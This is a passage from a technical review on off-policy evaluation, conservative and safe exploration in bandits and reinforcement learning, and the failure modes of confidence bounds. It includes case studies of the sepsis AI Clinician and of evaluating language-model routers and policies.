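In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues tested the kind of problem that optimism should help with. They trained a Qwen model on 12,000 mathematics problems that it had failed to solve in two attempts, then gave it 16 attempts at each problem in three benchmarks. The average share solved rose from 56.9% without a bonus to between 61.9% and 62.8% with one. On problems from the 2025 AIME, a difficult school competition, the share rose from 23.2% to as much as 29.5%.

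The new bonus, however, uses rarity in place of a confidence bound, because Li and colleagues consider explicit uncertainty estimates too computationally demanding for large language models. A rare answer may be a good one that hasn't been discovered, but it may also be nonsense that any reward model would score low with little uncertainty. The study shows that encouraging unusual answers can help, but it doesn't test whether an upper bound would be a better way to choose which ones to encourage.

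Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, question whether RLHF needs optimism. They study a learner that acts only on its current estimates, and prove that its regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. In their simulations, it did about as well as more complicated methods that use confidence bounds.

Overlap is again the explanation, because the penalty for moving away from the original model, with strength 1/η, keeps the best policy random. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the probability of any answer can rise or fall by a factor of at most e^η. The learner therefore never abandons an answer that the original model might give, and it can recover from early bad luck. Regret here also counts the penalty, so the learner is compared with the best policy that stays near the original model. An excellent answer that the original model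 almost never gives adds little to that policy's reward after the penalty.

This guarantee depends heavily on the strength of the penalty because the regret limit contains the same factor, e^η, which is 2.7 for η = 1 and about 22,000 for η = 10. The greedy rule is safe under a strong penalty (small η), and a bonus adds little. If the penalty is weak, the policy can move far from the original model, the limit becomes too loose to be reassuring, and deliberate exploration is more likely to be worthwhile.

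## Can exploration be optimistic and safe at the same time?

Upper bounds encourage exploration and lower bounds limit harm, so the obvious way to combine them is to use each for a different decision:

1. Use the lower bounds to decide which policies the learner may run.
2. Among those, run the policy with the highest upper bound.

If the first step admits only policies whose lower bound is at least the baseline's value, the learner never tries policy B from the two-policy example. To explore policies like B, the learner must be allowed to risk a small loss.

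### A budget for exploration

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, proposed limiting the total loss instead of judging each policy separately. Their example is a fictional company that wants to try new versions of its website but cannot afford, at any point, to have lost more than 10% of its usual revenue. After every round, the learner's total expected reward must be at least (1−α) times what the baseline would have earned, with α = 0.10 in this case. The learner doesn't know the true values of the new policies, so it checks their lower bounds:

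(lower bounds of all policies run so far, added up) + (lower bound of the proposed policy) ≥ (1 − α) × t × J(baseline)

Here t is the number of rounds, including the proposed one, and baseline rounds count at their known value. The learner proposes the policy with the highest upper bound. It runs that policy if the condition holds and the baseline otherwise.

With α = 0.10, each round must contribute 0.495 on average. A baseline round earns 0.55, so it adds 0.055 to the exploration budget. A trial of B counts as 0.393, its lower bound, so it uses 0.102 of that budget. The learner can therefore try B after two baseline rounds.

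| α | Added by a baseline round | Used by a trial of B | Baseline rounds before the first trial | Largest long-run share for B | Largest share for a policy with no data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.055 | 0.102 | 2 | 35% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 0.0055 | 0.1515 | 28 | 3.5% | 1% |

The last two columns show what off-policy evaluation contributes. A policy with no data has a lower bound of zero, so with α = 0.10 the learner can run it in 10% of rounds, much like an ordinary A/B test on 10% of the traffic. The old logs raise B's lower bound to 0.393, so the learner can run B in 35% of rounds.

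These figures assume that B's bounds stay the same, but every trial narrows them. If each case is a success or a failure and B keeps succeeding 64% of the time, about 20 trials raise its lower bound to 0.495. With α = 0.10, further trials of B then use none of the budget. The learner also revalues the earlier trials at the new lower bound, which restores some of the budget they used. A real learner would have to wait longer than the table suggests, because checking the bounds in every round requires wider margins.

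The limit applies to expected rewards, so bad luck can still push actual revenue below it. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) instead applies the limit to the rewards actually received, for fields such as health care and investment that cannot tolerate larger losses. It assumes that the baseline's reward is known and constant.

### How much the budget slows learning

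A learner could also run the baseline until it had saved enough to cover all the losses exploration might cause, a method Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst. Exploring two policies over a million rounds loses at most about 13,000 in total, by the UCB limit given earlier. Saving that much at 0.055 per round would take about 240,000 baseline rounds.

Their own algorithm, Conservative UCB, starts exploring as soon as it can afford a trial and returns to the baseline when the budget runs low. BudgetFirst's regret guarantee is worse than UCB's by a factor of about 1/(αJ(baseline)), which is 18 for α = 0.10 and 182 for α = 0.01. Conservative UCB only adds a term to the regret, roughly proportional to

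K / (α J(baseline))

where K is the number of new policies. Apart from a logarithmic factor, this term does not grow with the number of rounds, so its effect on the average round fades. Wu and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, no algorithm can avoid an extra cost of about this size.

In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) ran a simulation in which most of the slowdown came from loose lower bounds rather than from the safety requirement itself. A learner that checked the requirement using the true values had almost the same regret as unconstrained UCB, while a learner that used lower bounds had much higher regret.

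The first of their two improvements replaces the separate lower bounds for past trials with the total reward received, minus a single margin. Adding up separate bounds assumes every policy's estimate was too high at once. If a learner spreads 100 trials evenly over 25 policies, the separate margins add up to about five times the margin for the total.

The second improvement applies when the most optimistic policy fails the check. The learner then runs the policy with the highest upper bound among those that pass, instead of going straight back to the baseline. With α = 0.01, the learner runs the baseline 28 times before trying B under the original rule. Under the improved rule, it can run A from the start, because A's lower bound of 0.567 is above the required 0.5445. Each round of A adds at least 0.0225 to the budget, so the learner can try B after seven rounds.

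Garcelon and colleagues also consider a manager who checks the results only every few days. If the first check comes after 100 rounds and α is 0.01, the learner can start with three trials of B, because the 97 baseline rounds that follow would make up for them before the check. The less often the manager checks, the closer the regret gets to that of unconstrained exploration.

### When a trial changes what comes next

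In these examples, the baseline is worth 0.55 in every round, whatever the learner did before. This may not be true when actions affect later states. If a shop tries a new ordering rule and fills its warehouse with unwanted goods, going back to the old rule will not immediately restore the shop's usual profit.

*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) extended the budget to such problems. Its algorithm, CUCRL2, makes an optimistic plan, then calculates the reward that plan would earn under the least favourable plausible model of the environment. The learner follows the plan if the budget can cover that pessimistic result, and otherwise follows the baseline. The calculation also allows for the time a policy may need to recover from a bad starting state.

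Total regret still grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, as it does without the constraint. But the guarantee allows the number of baseline steps to grow at that rate too, whereas in a bandit problem that number stays nearly constant. The theory assumes that every policy can eventually get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover problems where mistakes can be irreversible.

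The test of CUCRL2 used a simulated shop with room for six items. The baseline earned an average of 0.565 per step, and the best policy 0.603. Each of the 100 runs lasted 70,000 steps. CUCRL2 never broke the limit during the first 15,000 steps, the period the researchers checked. The unconstrained version often broke it, especially when α was small, but learned faster.

### Conservative OPTIMIST

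*Conservative Optimistic Policy Optimization via Multiple Importance Sampling* (Azize and Gaizi, 2021) applies the budget to OPTIMIST, which evaluates every candidate policy using the trajectories of all past policies. The resulting algorithm, Conservative OPTIMIST, is the most direct combination of off-policy intervals with safe and optimistic exploration. In each round, if the current lower bounds meet the budget condition, it runs the policy that OPTIMIST would run. Otherwise, it runs the baseline.

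For returns between 0 and 1, the multiplier in the margin is 1.75 for the lower bound and 2.75 for the upper bound, because only the upper bound has to allow for what capping the weights removed. Policies share trajectories, so a trial of one policy can also raise another's lower bound and bring that policy within the safety limit without a trial of its own.

An improved version first finds all the candidates that meet the condition and then runs the one with the highest upper bound, as Garcelon and colleagues suggested. Azize and Gaizi proved that regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, for both a finite set of policies and a continuous range. The extra term for safety is proportional to v, the largest mean squared weight, while OPTIMIST's ordinary regret depends on the square root of v. Poor overlap therefore weakens the guarantee more when the learner must also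 be safe.

Their experiment used the six-item inventory problem, with 10,000 steps, α = 0.1 and 20 runs. OPTIMIST did worse than the baseline throughout, and its regret grew linearly. Conservative OPTIMIST stayed close to the baseline. Azize and Gaizi attribute OPTIMIST's poor performance to the candidate policies, which were linear, while the best ordering rule orders nothing until stock falls to a threshold.

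This shows that the constraint can contain a failing learner, but not that the learner can improve safely, because always running the baseline would have given about the same result. The experiment covered only the first version of the algorithm. The theory also assumes that the baseline is one of the candidate policies, which doesn't seem to hold here, since the baseline was a threshold rule too.

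### Screening policies written by a language model

Conservative OPTIMIST might have done more than match the baseline if it had had better candidates. *InvEvolve* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to generate better candidates. Given a product's past demand, the model writes ordering rules as short, readable programs. The system then replays the recorded demand and calculates how much each rule would have saved compared with a reference policy.

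A rule passes the safety screen if the lower bound on its saving is at least ξ, an allowance for differences between past and future demand. For example, if ξ is 4, a rule with an estimated saving of 12 and an error margin of 5 passes, because its lower bound is 7. Among the rules that pass, the system deploys the one with the highest upper bound. If none pass, it keeps the reference policy.

The theory gives a minimum probability of finding a safe improvement:

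1 − δ − (1 − q)ᴶ

Here J is the number of attempts, and each attempt has at least probability q of producing a rule good enough to pass. With δ = 0.05, q = 0.05 and 60 attempts, the probability is at least 90%. The guarantee assumes that the bounds remain valid even though the model receives the results of its earlier rules and can adapt later ones to the same data.

Huang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model and counted a success whenever the model's rule had a lower cost over the next 30 days than the best of five standard policies.

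| Test | InvEvolve | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 30 synthetic cases | 25 successes (83%) | same model before training: 13 (43%) |
| 30 cases from retail data | 20 successes (67%) | two deep-learning methods: 11 (37%) and 16 (53%) |

In the successful cases, costs fell by an average of 15.9% on the synthetic data and 9.2% on the retail data. The researchers also looked for new general-purpose rules in 96 classical inventory scenarios. The better of the two rules they found beat a strong standard policy by more than 2% in 41 scenarios and was more than 2% worse in eight.

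The 83% calls for some caution because it was the highest score any version of the model reached on those 30 cases during training. Further training lowered the score to 67%. If the researchers used these scores to choose the version, the winner's curse will have inflated the result.

The tests also provide little evidence about the combined rule. In the basic version of InvEvolve, every rule has the same number of replays and the same error margin, so the rule with the highest upper bound also has the highest estimate. Optimism is also less useful here because the shop records demand whichever rule it uses, so it can evaluate a new rule without running it, except where empty shelves hid some of the demand. Huang and colleagues used practical adjustments to ξ and the error margins in their experiments, so the results do not directly test the formal safety guarantee either.

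### A limit on every trial

A clinic cannot replay its records to find out how a patient would have responded to another treatment. It may also be unable to accept a safety limit that applies only on average. With α = 0.10, a learner that has run the baseline 1,000 times has a budget of 55, enough for 111 consecutive rounds of a policy that never succeeds. An advertiser might accept that, but a doctor could not justify harming one patient because earlier patients did well.

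Some methods therefore apply the limit to every round. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires each action's expected reward to be at least (1−α) times the baseline's. B would fail this test even with α = 0.10, because its lower bound is below 0.495, and no number of baseline rounds would compensate. The learner can make progress only if trying safe options provides information about the others.

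SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, relies on similar settings having similar results. It starts with at least one setting known to be safe and repeats three steps:

1. Add a new setting to the safe set if its value must be above the safety limit, given the lower bound of a nearby safe setting and the most the value could change over the distance between them.
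2. Within the safe set, find the settings that might be the best and those that might allow the set to grow.
3. Try whichever of these has the widest interval.

Suppose the safety limit is 0.50 and the value changes by at most 0.02 for each unit of stimulation. If a setting of 10 has a lower bound of 0.60, everything from 5 to 15 is safe. If trials at 15 then give a lower bound of 0.58, the safe range extends to 19.

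The third step differs from the combined rule at the start of this section. Sui and colleagues also tested that rule, under the name SAFE-UCB. It sometimes got stuck because nothing in the rule leads the learner to try a mediocre setting at the edge of the safe set. In the example, 15 may be clearly worse than 10, but the learner has to try 15 to reach a better setting at 18. On 100 randomly generated functions, SafeOpt had lower average regret than SAFE-UCB.

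The difference was smaller in two tests on real data. One used film ratings, with the average rating as the limit, and the other used muscle responses to electrical stimulation in rats with spinal injuries. SafeOpt and SAFE-UCB rarely broke the limit in the film test, and in both tests the options they chose had similar average results. An ordinary optimistic method broke the limit quickly.

SafeOpt's guarantee depends on knowing in advance how smooth the unknown function is. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that, as far as its authors know, all earlier implementations replaced the proper error margins with a rule of thumb. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) shows that this can cause violations of the safety limit. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates the smoothness from data and proves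 a safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm.

### Good policies that stay out of reach

With a budget, caution mostly delays exploration. As long as the baseline earns some reward and its value does not depend on earlier trials, the budget keeps growing and eventually covers a trial of any policy. But if every trial has to be safe, the learner may never be able to try some good policies.

Suppose that in the stimulation example, settings from 20 to 30 are harmful and the best setting is 40. SafeOpt starts at 10 and extends its safe set towards 20, but it cannot learn that 40 is safe without trying something in between. Sui and colleagues conclude that no safe algorithm can be sure of finding the best setting overall, so they guarantee only a setting close to the best one reachable through safe trials. *BOATS* (2024), a study of controlling unstable combustion, raises the same problem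 for separate safe regions. The learner would need a safe starting point above 30, since more trials around 10 would not help.

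## When should a confidence bound not be trusted?

Suppose the behaviour policy takes a certain action 1% of the time and the target policy always takes it. The action succeeds half the time, so the target policy is worth 0.5. The action has a 37% chance of never appearing in a log of 100 records. If it never appears, every importance weight is zero, so the estimate and the sample variance are both zero, and an interval that relies on the sample variance has zero width.

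When the action is missing from the log, the lower bound of 0 is correct and harmless, because a cautious organisation keeps its baseline. But the upper bound of 0 is wrong, and an optimistic learner that relies on it will never try the action, because any policy with a recorded success looks better. The learner therefore never collects the data that would correct the mistake. The same interval results if the action appears in the log but fails every time. These two cases make up about 61% of logs. The reflected upper bound, which starts from the best possible return, is 1 when the action is missing, so the learner could still try it.

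An interval of zero width is easy to spot, but in a log with hundreds of states, a missing action may affect only part of the estimate, and the interval will look normal. An analyst therefore has to check the assumptions behind a bound separately.

| Assumption | Symptom of failure | Available check |
|---|---|---|
| The log has enough overlap with the target policy | A few huge weights, or none | Count the relevant records and compute the effective sample size |
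| The behaviour probabilities are correct | An average weight far from 1 in a large log | Compare stated probabilities with observed frequencies |
| The fitted models can represent the truth | Impossible values, or results that change with the model | Refit with richer models and other descriptions of the state |
| No unrecorded cause affects both action and outcome | Often none | Expert judgement, or a randomised trial |
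| The environment has not changed | The old policy's results drift | Fresh outcomes from each new period |
| Nobody has reused the data for repeated tests | Good results fade on new data | Held-back data, stricter error limits or a confidence sequence |

### Overlap and behaviour probabilities

If there is overlap and the behaviour probabilities are correct, the importance weights average 1 in the long run. Checking this average is easy, but the check is weak in small logs. In the opening example, the average weight has a standard error of about 1 with 100 records, so an average of 0 is not surprising. With 10,000 records the standard error is 0.1, and an average of 0.5 would be a clear warning.

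If the system took the action 1% of the time but recorded the probability as 2%, every weight would be half its correct value. The weights would then average 0.5, and the estimate would also be half what it should be. Errors also multiply over a trajectory. If each ratio is 10% too large, the weight of a 20-step trajectory is 6.7 times its correct value.

Hospitals and many other organisations never recorded the probability of each action, so analysts have to estimate it by fitting a model of what the staff did. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) finds that better calibrated models of behaviour give better importance-sampling estimates. A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about 20% of the patients to whom it gives a 20% chance of receiving a certain drug did receive it.

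### Models that are too simple

The minimax interval is valid if either its class of Q-functions or its class of visit ratios contains the true function. When an analyst relies on the Q-function class, enlarging it makes the interval more likely to be valid, while enlarging the visit-ratio class makes the interval narrower. *Minimax Value Interval for Off-Policy Evaluation and Policy Optimization* also shows that if the Q-function class contains a close approximation of the true Q-function, the bounds can be wrong only by a correspondingly small amount. An analyst can therefore enlarge that class and check whether the endpoints move much, although in a small log they may also move because of sampling error.

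The description of the state can matter as much as the model. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, studied treatment policies for sepsis, an infection that causes organs to fail. They grouped measurements from 19,275 intensive-care patients into 100 clusters, which served as the states. When they repeated the clustering from different random starts, the new policies agreed with the original one on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, the agreement fell to 14%. A confidence interval for one of these policies treats the clusters as fixed, so it doesn't account for this instability.

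Simple arithmetic can also expose a bad model. Gottesman and colleagues scored survival as +100 and death as −100, with a discount factor of 0.95 and an average of 13 steps per patient. The value of a policy with death rate m is then roughly

0.95¹³ × 100 × (1 − 2m)

The actual death rate of 21% gives a value of about 30, and a death rate of zero would give about 51. The fitted model estimated the learned policy's value at about 70, which would require no deaths and much shorter stays. Its estimates varied little between random splits of the data, so an interval based on that variation would have been narrow.

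### Hidden causes

Doctors see things that the database does not contain. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severe cases, but the database does not show which half.

| Patients | Share that doctors treat | Survival if treated | Survival if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| Severe | 80% | 60% | 50% |

The survival rate would be 75% if doctors treated every patient and 70% if they treated none. But in the log, 66% of treated patients and 82% of untreated patients survive, because doctors mostly treat the severe cases. Off-policy evaluation reproduces the log's figures, so it ranks treating nobody above treating everyone.

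The data would pass the checks for overlap and behaviour probabilities. Half the patients received the treatment, so overlap is high, and the average weight is about 1. With 100 records, a 95% interval for treating everyone would be about 0.53 to 0.79, which contains the true value of 0.75. With 10,000 records, the interval would narrow to 0.65 to 0.67, which excludes the true value.

Gottesman and colleagues stress that statistics alone cannot establish that the data include every such cause. They advise asking clinicians whether the patient description omits anything important. A randomised trial removes the problem because it assigns treatment at random, whereas a doctor's choice depends on how ill the patient is.

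### A changed environment

A confidence bound applies only to the conditions under which the log was collected. *Causal Judge Evaluation*, by Landesberg and Narayan (2025), shows how large the error can be when those conditions change. Its method uses a cheap AI judge to score answers and a small sample of trusted labels to correct the scores. In tests on 9,999 pairs of answers, the interval extended about 0.015 on either side of the estimate. When 30% of the labels in the correction sample were positive, compared with 51% in the test data, the estimates had a bias of 0.14, roughly nine times that margin.

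Their remedy is an audit for each new policy or time period. The analyst collects perhaps 50 to 200 trusted labels and tests whether the average error of the corrected scores is zero. If it isn't, the analyst repeats the correction with new labels or declines to report a value.

Passing the audit is weaker evidence than failing it. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 50 errors has a standard error of 0.028, and a test at the 5% level would miss a bias of 0.03 about four times out of five. Errors in different groups of users can also cancel out, so Landesberg and Narayan suggest separate checks at different score levels when the decision requires them.

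### Repeated looks and confidence sequences

An ordinary 95% interval is valid for a sample size fixed in advance, but many analysts check their results as the data arrive and stop when the results look conclusive. If an analyst computes a normal 95% interval after each tenth of the data, the chance that at least one of the ten intervals misses the true value is about 19%.

A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals that are all valid simultaneously:

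P(Lₜ ≤ J(π) ≤ Uₜ for every t) ≥ 1 − δ

Here t is the number of records so far. An analyst can check the bound after each record and stop for any reason, because the guarantee holds at every stopping time.

The simplest way to build a bound that stays valid over repeated looks at the data is to divide the error probability δ among the looks. Giving look number k an error probability of δ / (k(k+1)) works for an unlimited number of looks, because these fractions add up to δ. However, the margin soon becomes wide. At the tenth look, a one-sided 95% guarantee needs a margin of about 3.3 standard errors, compared with 1.645 for a single look.

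The betting method is less wasteful because it needs no correction for the number of looks. Its 5% limit on the gambler's chance of reaching 20 units holds however long the game lasts. The method of Waudby-Smith and colleagues also allows the behaviour policy to change in response to earlier results, as it does when a learner is exploring.

Since all the intervals should contain the same value, the analyst can keep only the range they share. If the March interval is 0.40 to 0.50 and the June interval is 0.55 to 0.60, no value lies in both. Either this is one of the 5% of cases in which at least one interval misses the true value, or an assumption is wrong. A change in the environment is a likely cause.

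A confidence sequence for one policy does not correct for having chosen that policy from many. In simulations in *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification* (Bourigault and Bourigault, 2026), a rule that ignored the policy search made wrong certifications about 10% of the time, twice its stated limit of 5%. Using separate parts of the data for search and testing kept the guarantee but needed 1.4 to 1.9 times as many records as a comparable method that used the whole sample and corrected for the search.

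### Rare disasters

Even when every assumption holds, a bound on the average loss may be the wrong bound to use. Suppose policy C causes a loss of 1 in every case, while policy D causes a loss of 100 in 1% of cases and no loss in the rest. Both have an average loss of 1, and with enough data both could have a confidence interval of 0.99 to 1.01. A hospital would probably care about D's rare, large losses, though an insurer might not.

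A *quantile* limits how often bad outcomes occur. The 99% quantile is the smallest loss that at most 1% of cases exceed. To show that it is no higher than a budget τ, the analyst has to show that

P(loss > τ) ≤ 0.01

This probability is the average of a quantity that is 1 when a case exceeds the budget and 0 otherwise, so the analyst can weight and bound it like any other average.

But a quantile does not limit how large the worst losses are. Policy D's 99% quantile is 0, because only 1% of its cases exceed 0, so D looks better than C. The *tail average*, also called conditional value at risk, is the average loss in the worst cases. For the worst 1%, it is 1 under C and 100 under D. A general formula is

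tail average = min over c of [ c + E[max(loss − c, 0)] / (1 − p) ]

where 1 − p is the share of cases in the tail. Any c gives a number at least as high as the tail average, so the analyst can fix c in advance and put an upper bound on the average excess above it. The division by 1 − p makes this demanding. For the worst 1%, an uncertainty of 0.1 in the average excess becomes an uncertainty of 10 in the tail average.

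Other methods predict the outcome of a single case. *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* presents a method for computing a range that should contain at least a chosen share of future rewards, with a chosen confidence. The method keeps each record with a probability proportional to its weight, so the remaining records resemble data from the target policy. If the largest weight is 100, about 100 of 10,000 records remain. Suppose half of these train a model and the other 50 calibrate the range. A range for 95% of rewards at 95% confidence needs at least 59 calibration records, so with 50 the method returns an unlimited range, which is useless for planning but not misleading.

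### How much data a quantile bound needs

Bourigault and Bourigault examined how poor overlap affects the certification of quantiles. In their main application, an operator has several language models and chooses among K *routers*, which are policies that decide which model answers each request. The router must keep a share p of requests within a cost budget. Let W be the largest importance weight, and let m be the difference between the permitted share of failures and the router's true share. In the class of problems they analysed, the number of records needed is proportional to

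W (1 − p) ln(K/δ) / m²

The title uses "cliffs" informally. In the formula, the amount of data required grows steadily with the largest weight, so a largest weight five times as big requires about five times the data. The paper's experiments on RouterBench, a collection of 36,481 prompts with answers from five models, followed this pattern. The table gives the number of records needed for a 90% chance of certification with 32 routers.

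| Share of requests within budget | Largest weight 5 | Largest weight 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 4,400 |
| 95% | 1,900 | 8,600 |
| 99% | 8,600 | 50,300 |

With a log of fixed size, the loss can still seem abrupt. For 32 routers and a 5% error probability, the range term of the empirical Bernstein inequality alone is about 16.7 × W/n. To certify that at most 5% of requests exceed the budget, that term must be below 0.05, which takes at least 1,670 records when W is 5 and 8,350 when W is 25. An operator with 5,000 records may be able to certify a good router when W is 5, but cannot certify any router when W is 25, even one that never exceeds the budget.

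An organisation can also lose a certificate by storing too little information. Suppose a monitoring system keeps the weighted records of requests that stayed within budget and enters a zero for each failure. The operator can then no longer tell which model caused the failures. Bourigault and Bourigault proved that this can multiply the data requirement by about p / (1 − p), which is 99 for a 99% quantile. Storing the sum of each router's weights and the sum of their squares recovers the better bound. With 3,640 RouterBench records and p = 0.95, the recovered bound certified a router in every trial, and the average quality of the deployed router was 0.61. Without those sums, the bound certified a router in only 0.3% of trials, so the operator almost always had to use a reference router of quality 0.31.

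They also tested a certificate on new requests. The upper bound on the failure rate was 9.7%, below the limit of 10%. On 2,000 new problems, the router exceeded its budget 102 times, or 5.1%, which is well below the bound.

### The AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018) describes the best-known medical use of these bounds, in a system that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The system chooses among 25 dose combinations every four hours. Its developers grouped patients into 750 states and scored survival as +100 and death as −100.

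The developers of an AI treatment policy trained 500 versions on different random samples from one hospital's records and evaluated each on the remaining patients, using weighted importance sampling and the bootstrap. They chose the version with the highest 95% lower bound. Choosing the best of 500 bounds risks the winner's curse, but they then tested the selected policy on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals. The median estimate was 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the doctors, and the developers called the AI's value "on average reliably higher".

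New data corrects for the search, but not for poor overlap. Patient records averaged about 14 decisions. Even if doctors chose the recommended action half the time, independently at each step, they would match it 14 times in a row for only 1 patient in 16,000. The developers avoided weights of zero by giving all other actions a combined probability of 1% under the evaluated policy, but a single departure from the recommended action still reduces a patient's weight by a factor of roughly 2,400, other things being equal. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019) reports that, for one sepsis policy, 3,855 patients gave an effective sample size of only a few dozen.

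The estimate also looks too good. With the study's discount factor of 0.99 and 14 steps, the doctors' 56.9 corresponds to a death rate of about 17%, close to the 16.4% of patients who actually died in hospital. The AI's 84.5 corresponds to a death rate between 1% and 2%. Even without discounting, it would imply a rate below 8%. Changing the doses of two treatments is unlikely to have so large an effect, especially since the paper notes that attempts to develop new sepsis treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years.

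Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out another warning sign in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. A policy of giving no drugs at all usually scored higher than the doctors. To see how this can happen, suppose 70% of patients are mild cases who never receive drugs, and 95% of them survive. The other 30% are severe cases who always receive drugs, and 70% of them survive, though only 20% would without drugs.

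| Quantity | Survival rate |
|---|---|
| Doctors' policy | 87.5% |
| No drugs, true value | 72.5% |
| No drugs, plain importance sampling | 66.5% |
| No drugs, weighted importance sampling | 95% |

The log has no untreated severe cases. Plain importance sampling effectively counts them as deaths, which keeps a lower bound safe. Weighted importance sampling effectively assumes they would have done as well as the mild cases. The average weight of 0.7 would reveal the problem, but weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights, so the average doesn't show in the result.

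Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied for the developers in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They agreed that the evaluation of the no-drug policy includes only the healthiest patients, and concluded that its score is not comparable with the others. They argued that the AI policy is very different because it gives more vasopressors than doctors do. They had also excluded rare actions. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time.

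This reply shows that the AI policy is not effectively a no-drug policy, but it does not show that the AI policy's own estimate is free of the same bias, which can affect any policy whose matching patients are unusually healthy. An action that doctors take 5% of the time in a given state also provides little overlap over 14 decisions. Komorowski and colleagues defended the bootstrap as accurate and safe enough for medicine, citing Thomas and colleagues among others. But *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015) used a moderately skewed distribution and unweighted averages in its simulation, which therefore provides little evidence about this case.

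According to *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024), Jeter and colleagues suggested a related danger, that the learned policy may recommend dangerous treatments to the sickest patients. The usual treatments have consistently poor outcomes in this group, while a rarely used treatment can have a high estimate by luck. Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's developers, saw the same tendency in their own experiments, where the learned policies often recommended minimal treatment for very ill patients.

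They also compared ways of evaluating a sepsis policy over 50 random splits of the data. The unweighted estimates varied over a range many orders of magnitude wider than the possible range of −100 to 100. A weighted doubly robust estimator seemed to favour the learned policy over the doctors, but it relied partly on the over-optimistic model described earlier. The possible advantage disappeared with a weighted estimator that used no model.

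Komorowski and colleagues stated in 2019 that the system was "nowhere near ready as a medical device" and needed prospective testing. If doctors follow the AI's advice only some of the time, patients are treated under a mixture of its policy and the doctors' own choices, and a bound on the AI's policy does not apply to that mixture. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) examined how critical-care physicians respond to such advice. It compared how often they chose the treatment that experts had rated best for each case with how often they would have done so by always following the AI. It also recorded whether they chose a plan that the AI had mentioned, a similar one or something else.

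### Evaluating language models

Landesberg and Narayan tested whether confidence intervals for language models have their stated coverage. They used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare AI systems, and five policies, each a language model with particular instructions. A cheap model, GPT-4.1 nano, scored the answers. They treated GPT-5's scores, which cost about 16 times as much, as the truth.

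| Method | Coverage rate of 95% intervals | Pairs of policies in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores from the cheap judge | 0% | 91% |
| Corrected scores, with uncertainty in the correction | about 95% | 92% to 94% |
| Self-normalised importance sampling | 98% | 38% |

The raw intervals failed because they measured only the variation in the judge's scores, while most of the error came from the judge's bias. Even after the scores were corrected, intervals that treated the correction as exact, though it was an estimate, covered the true value in only 15% to 52% of repetitions. Landesberg and Narayan reached about 95% coverage by repeating the correction in every bootstrap sample and adjusting for its remaining bias.

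The intervals in the last row have an excellent coverage rate but are nearly useless. They contained the true values because they were very wide, and the typical error of the point estimates was 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Guessing would put half the pairs in the right order.

Smoothing the weights didn't solve the problem, though Landesberg and Narayan had expected it to. For a policy with different instructions, it raised the effective sample size from 0.6% of the log to 95%, but across all the policies only 47% of pairs were in the right order. Smoothing makes the weights more equal but doesn't add relevant answers to the log. For the three policies that differed from the logging policy, only 19% to 49% of the logged answers were typical of what the new policy would write. Landesberg and Narayan recommend not relying on logs alone if this share is below 70%.

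The recorded probabilities were also unreliable. One policy was an exact copy of the logging policy, so its effective sample size should have been about 100%, but it was 26%. Comparing the logging policy with an exact copy is a good test of the recorded probabilities in any system that can run the comparison.

Their successful method avoids off-policy evaluation by generating new answers from each policy. This is often easy with a language model, but a past patient can't be treated again under a new policy. The 95% coverage is for GPT-5's scores rather than users' opinions, and it excludes a policy that gave deliberately unhelpful answers. The audit caught that policy because its corrected scores were 0.31 too high on average.

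When users choose which model to use, hidden causes return. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, give the example of a reader who likes concise writing, selects a model known for it and then rates its summaries highly. The ratings reflect the reader's taste as well as the model's quality. Jin and Syrgkanis proved that two other sources are together enough to estimate each model's value:

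1. A small experiment assigns models at random and shows how people rate a given answer to a given request.
2. A replay runs every model on stored requests and shows what each would have answered.

Averaging the ratings from the experiment over the answers from the replay gives the model's value. The large log of users' own choices can reduce random error but isn't necessary. In a summarisation test with 2,000 logged ratings and 20 randomised ones, combining the two gave a regret of 0.0128, compared with 0.0170 for the experiment alone. With 200 randomised ratings, the log no longer helped, and the experiment alone did slightly better, with a regret of 0.0121.

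The theorem assumes that a model's answer depends only on the stored request and chance. This is reasonable for a single answer but generally fails in a long conversation, where what users write influences later answers. The tests simulated how users choose models and measured the quality of recommendations, so they provide no evidence about interval coverage.

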